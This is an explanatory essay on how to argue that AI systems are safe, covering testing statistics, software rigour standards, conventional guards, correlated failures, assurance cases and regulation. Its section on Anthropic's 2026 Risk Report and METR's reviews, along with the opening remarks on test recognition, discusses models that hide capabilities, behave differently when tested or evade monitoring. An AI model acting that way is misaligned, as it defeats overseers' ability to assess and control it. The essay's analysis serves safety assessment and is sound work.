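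Even a simulator that reproduces every situation in the right proportions can give misleading results if some small clue reveals the test, because the model may then behave differently from how it would in real use. Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real tasks, and can set aside runs in which the model's output mentions a test. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 runs, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful behaviour. If 800 of those runs are set aside, only 200 remain and the limit rises to 1.5%. This figure assumes that the model's output mentions the test whenever the model recognises one, and that the remaining 200 runs are typical of its real work.

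## Safety arguments that do not rest on a failure probability

If neither tests nor field data can show that a system fails rarely enough, its developers need another kind of argument. They can point to the care they took in building it, guard the AI with a simpler system, or show that they did everything reasonable to reduce the risk. They may also have to explain in writing why this makes the system safe enough.

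### Rigour in proportion to danger

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, normally rates a hazard by its severity and probability. For software it replaces probability with the amount of control the software has, because nobody can work out the failure probability of a single software function from historical data. The two ratings give an index from 1 to 4, where 1 demands the most work:

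| The software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It acts with no time for anything else to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| It acts, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It acts, but several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It only informs people's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

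At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the safety functions in depth. At index 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. If developers don't do all the work for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high.

A model that suggests routes to a lorry driver would have an index of 3, even if a bad suggestion could send the lorry over a weak bridge. If the same model drove the lorry, the index would be 1. The index of 3 assumes that the driver actually makes the decision, which human supervisors often fail to do.

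This method depends on the premise that careful development leaves few dangerous faults. The premise is well supported for conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers of commercial aircraft software follow strict procedures, and that the aircraft's safety record justifies confidence in those procedures.

A good development process is weaker evidence of safety for a trained model than for conventional software. The required analyses examine the design and the code, which show how a network learns but not what it has learned. Some standard checks also become almost uninformative. For the most critical aviation software, tests must exercise every statement and every branch in the code. A simple neural network has hardly any branches, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of its code, and passing that check is almost no evidence that the network will handle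 other photographs correctly.

There is also no long service record of trained controllers developed to different grades that could show whether more careful training leads to fewer accidents. Khlaaf, who recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis for assessing AI, adds that rigorous development is meant to reduce risks, not to identify them. A team could document every item in its training data without noticing that no photograph shows a person in a wheelchair.

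Process evidence remains useful, but mostly for finding reasons to reject a system. If a developer can't say where the data came from or which version the testers used, an assessor has good reason to distrust the results. Even with perfect records, the assessor needs evidence about how the model behaves.

### Putting the AI behind a guard

Giving software less control lowers its index, and Harper endorsed similar advice in 2000: remove the AI, isolate it or withdraw from the project. On withdrawing, Harper quoted Peter Ladkin's reading of the British Computer Society's code of practice. Ladkin thought that engineers didn't have to accept a contract to do the impossible, but were obliged to say that nobody could yet do it. A customer who couldn't find a safety analyst would have to give up or "face jail".

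Engineers have since developed the second option, isolation, much further. A guard is a small conventional program that sits between the AI and the machine. When the AI proposes a command, such as a left turn, the guard uses its own measurements to calculate where that command would take the machine. If the result is within safe limits, the guard passes the command on. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe one.

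Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, so the safety argument doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. An industry standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this approach.

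Designers can sometimes change the job to make a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share the road with cars and pedestrians, but on its own fenced track it needs little more than a way to measure its speed and position.

If the guard fails independently of the AI, the rate of harm is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one unsafe command in 1,000. Then the rate of harm is

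10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Now suppose that 2% of the unsafe commands come from a sensor error that also blinds the guard. The guard misses all of these, so the rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.98 × 10⁻³ + 0.02 × 1) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is about 21 times as high. Making the guard perfect in every other respect would lower the rate only to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, so engineers whose design has a shared sensor should work on that sensor first.

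To keep the rate of harm at or below 2 × 10⁻⁷, no more than about one unsafe command in 1,000 could have a cause that also makes the guard fail. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 unsafe commands, none with a shared cause. At one unsafe command in 10,000 hours, that means 30 million hours of operation, the same time it would take to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ by testing the whole system. The guard makes the system safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate such a low rate unless engineers have some other reason to believe that the guard fails independently of the system it guards.

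Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude, more generally, that there is no feasible way to validate that two systems fail independently, though engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and can find evidence against it. More confidence would be justified if the two systems shared very little. For example, a guard that locates an aircraft by satellite has little in common with an AI that uses a camera, although both may lose power at the same moment.

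### Whether separately built systems fail separately

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. The researchers ran each program on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures had been independent.

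The programmers were students, and professionals might have done better. But Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a general reason to expect this result the year before. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, so if they failed independently, two programs would fail together once in a million. In fact, even if the two teams work separately, their programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of inputs, a hundred times as often.

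Machine-learning models have more in common than the students' programs did, because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them. These shared errors make one language model less useful for checking another, particularly as both improve.

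Redundancy can still help. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations of different perception systems are more reliable than the systems they contain. It is hard to estimate how much a particular combination helps, because some scenes are difficult for every system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person under the wheels of a Cruise driverless taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this scenario.

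They therefore recommend using different AI systems to reduce how often a strongly assured guard has to act. Nuclear power stations usually have three layers of control. An operational system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the first two don't keep it safe. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

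In a car, the main AI might recognise an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency braking system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second AI system, designed to treat the box as an unknown obstruction, could change lanes earlier so that the emergency brake is not needed.

The emergency brake is the weakest part of this plan. Strong assurance requires it to detect danger without machine learning, so it can perceive only crude features of the scene. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A more sensitive brake causes more false alarms, and sudden braking on a busy road is itself a hazard.

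Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. A guard that uses radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while one that uses cameras to look further ahead and controls the speed would be better on a highway. The car then needs a component that recognises which conditions it is in, and engineers must assure that component too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this recognition may be simple enough to do without AI.

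A guard needs a definition of "unsafe" that a simple program can check, such as the boundary on a map used for the unmanned aircraft. When a language model gives medical advice, no measurement separates a dangerous answer from a good one, so a guard would have to be about as capable in medicine as the model.

### Doing everything that is reasonably practicable

By 2020 Harper was working on an argument that doesn't require engineers to show that the total risk is below a given number. Under the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers and manufacturers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP). The courts take this to mean that employers and manufacturers must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In a prosecution, the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

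Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that a developer can meet this duty by showing that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more, that there was no better practicable way to meet the requirement, or that the cause of the harm was outside the scope of its work. The evidence has to be objective, so a company can't defend itself by saying that its engineers were careful. The test is whether a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified the hazard or thought of the missing safeguard.

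A safety case of this kind has to show that the developers searched exhaustively for hazards, analysed the system's whole scope of operation, considered every possible safeguard, and compared the costs and benefits of each.

The comparison needs an estimate of risk, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose adding a floor-level sensor to the robot waiter costs £500. The engineers guess that without it each robot would injure a child once in 200 years, and they value preventing such an injury at £200,000. Over a robot's five-year life, the sensor is worth 5 × £200,000 / 200 = £5,000, ten times its price. If "grossly disproportionate" means costing more than three times the benefit, the engineers would have to fit the sensor even if they had overestimated the injury rate by a factor of nearly 30. An error that large would be unacceptable in a claim that an airliner meets a target of 10⁻⁹.

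The argument therefore suits decisions about particular safeguards. It also requires a developer to consider options that the developer might ignore if it only had to meet a numerical target. A robot that already met its target would still need the sensor, because the sensor is cheap and would prevent injuries.

An open environment makes the duty harder to satisfy. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that if a robot could meet almost anything, its makers may be unable to show that a cause of harm was outside the scope of their work, or that they could not have done more to find it. Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis can at least help the makers show that they considered every category of thing.

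A more basic problem is that a developer can do everything reasonable and still have a dangerous product. Harper and Caleb-Solly admit that the remaining risk "is too great to be acceptable" in some cases, and say that legislators and politicians must decide where that boundary lies. Suppose a driverless taxi had every affordable safeguard and still killed twice as many people per mile as human drivers. Its makers might have met the duty in its design, but few people would want it on the road.

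Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for the benefit of others. But someone has to estimate a system's risk to find out whether it is below that limit. Reasonable practicability therefore avoids the need for a precise failure probability only when everyone already agrees that the risk is in the tolerable range.

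### Writing the argument down

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a main claim, such as "the drone will not leave its test range". They divide it into narrower claims that together imply it, for example that the navigation system reports the position correctly and that the guidance system can always turn the drone back in time. They keep dividing until each claim rests directly on evidence, such as a test result or a proof.

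This structure can combine all the other arguments. Careful development can support a claim about the guard's code, statistics can support a claim about the sensors, and a cost analysis can support a claim that no further safeguards are reasonably practicable. Critics can also see exactly what they would have to refute.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be strong enough that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion, and they want critics to attack it as part of the process. In their approach, which they call the dependability perspective, the case relies as little as possible on the AI. It rests on guards and other conventional parts, and on a thorough understanding of how they work. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which relies on careful training and testing of the AI. They accept that real systems fall between the two, and that a self-driving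 car needs some of both because its guards also have to perceive the road.

A conventional safety case includes a claim called innocuity, which says that anything in the product that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm. This usually concerns small things, such as unused functions in a software library. But if a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to summarise patients' notes, almost everything the model can do is outside the requirements. The hospital can block some of those abilities, but it would find it very hard to show that the rest are harmless.

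Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how a safety case can start with a modest claim and strengthen it over time. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a guard contains no dangerous faults, and it runs for 10,000 hours without a failure. By the statistics they cite, it will probably run for another 100,000 hours without one. That may be enough for the first year of a small fleet, and a successful first year supports a claim about the next. The earliest users bear more risk, so the risk estimated at the start must already be tolerable. Like the earlier calculation for a program that may be free of faults, this method works for a simple guard but not for a large neural network.

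Developers can also monitor the minor claims in a case while the system operates. If a case assumes that a car stays at least one metre from pedestrians, the car can record every time it comes closer, so developers can learn that the assumption is wrong without anyone being hurt. If one car often comes too close, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, the design or the case needs correcting.

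A written safety argument can be wrong, and people who set out to prove that something is safe tend to find what they expected. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel igniting on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

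In 2022 Kroll and Berzins described assurance cases for AI as ad hoc. Bloomfield and Rushby complain more specifically that the evidence often doesn't match the danger. Some developers speak of risks to human existence, which would call for more rigorous assurance than aircraft software requires, but they rely on tests and on "red teams" of people who try to provoke bad behaviour, without analysing how the harm could come about.

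### A safety case for a language model

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* is a detailed attempt to make such an argument for general-purpose AI. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, the company argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious damage without anyone noticing. Another is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone undetected. If such misalignment has gone undetected, the company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

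An argument from limited capability is attractive because it relies less on the system behaving well. If a robot arm is too weak to injure anyone, people next to it are safe from a blow whatever its software does. Similarly, if a model can't carry out a long plan without being caught, its aims matter much less. The argument requires that a catastrophe would take certain abilities, and that tests would have revealed those abilities if the model had them.

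METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

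The reviewers accepted the conclusion but thought it rested mostly on one claim. That claim is less secure than the robot arm's weakness. Engineers can measure a motor's force, which doesn't increase when somebody rewrites the instructions. A model's abilities depend on its tools and prompts, and on how skilfully testers draw those abilities out. A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument the possibility of stronger covert capabilities and of sudden changes in capabilities as models get larger.

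These apparently separate claims could also all fail for a single reason, just as the AI and the guard that used the same sensor could. A model that was good at concealing its behaviour might pass the tests of its capabilities and aims and also evade the monitoring. In its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) had already warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of their aims.

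A safety argument based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve, because a test can no longer show that a capability is limited once every new model passes it. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

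METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a safety case based on what models can't do may need replacing with every release.

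Outsiders also find these arguments hard to check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Some examples it withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the study of AI research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

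Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing such claims. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute, whereas an aircraft inspector can check a brake against its specification. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, either.

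Even so, the reviews have shown that a written case can be useful before anyone can make it convincing. In May, METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the text. Reviewers would have had much less to criticise if Anthropic had published only its rating.

### What current rules and standards accept

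Several standards now call for a safety argument and leave the developer to choose most of the evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and has extensive requirements for monitoring the case's assumptions in service. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI, in December 2024. It supplements the existing standards on faults and on the limits of systems that are working without faults. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for neural networks. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

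The 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from ISO and IEC sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first with existing safety standards. They can assess the second only partly with those standards, but can use other methods for the rest. No known methods are sufficient for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that affects safety only indirectly or not at all. Its guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't override the exclusion of AI from IEC 61508. Its planned successor is the ISO/IEC 22440 series.

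In aviation, EASA has adapted the level-of-rigour approach. Its guidance describes "learning assurance", which extends the rules for careful software development to the choice of data, the training and the testing of the trained model. Its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, published in November 2025, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, but not more autonomous systems, so the safety argument still includes a human, as it did under the old numerical targets.

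Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then eliminate or reduce them by design as far as technically feasible, and control those it can't eliminate. This resembles the British duty, except that the British test explicitly weighs the cost of each measure.

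The article also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't set the thresholds. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the article gives no number for that either. A provider could therefore comply with a careful argument and a modest statistical test, without demonstrating a failure probability anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹.

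The amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2025, other articles have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk and explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why each model meets them.

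For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also assesses its own compliance with the Act, so no outside assessor has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable before the system goes on the market.
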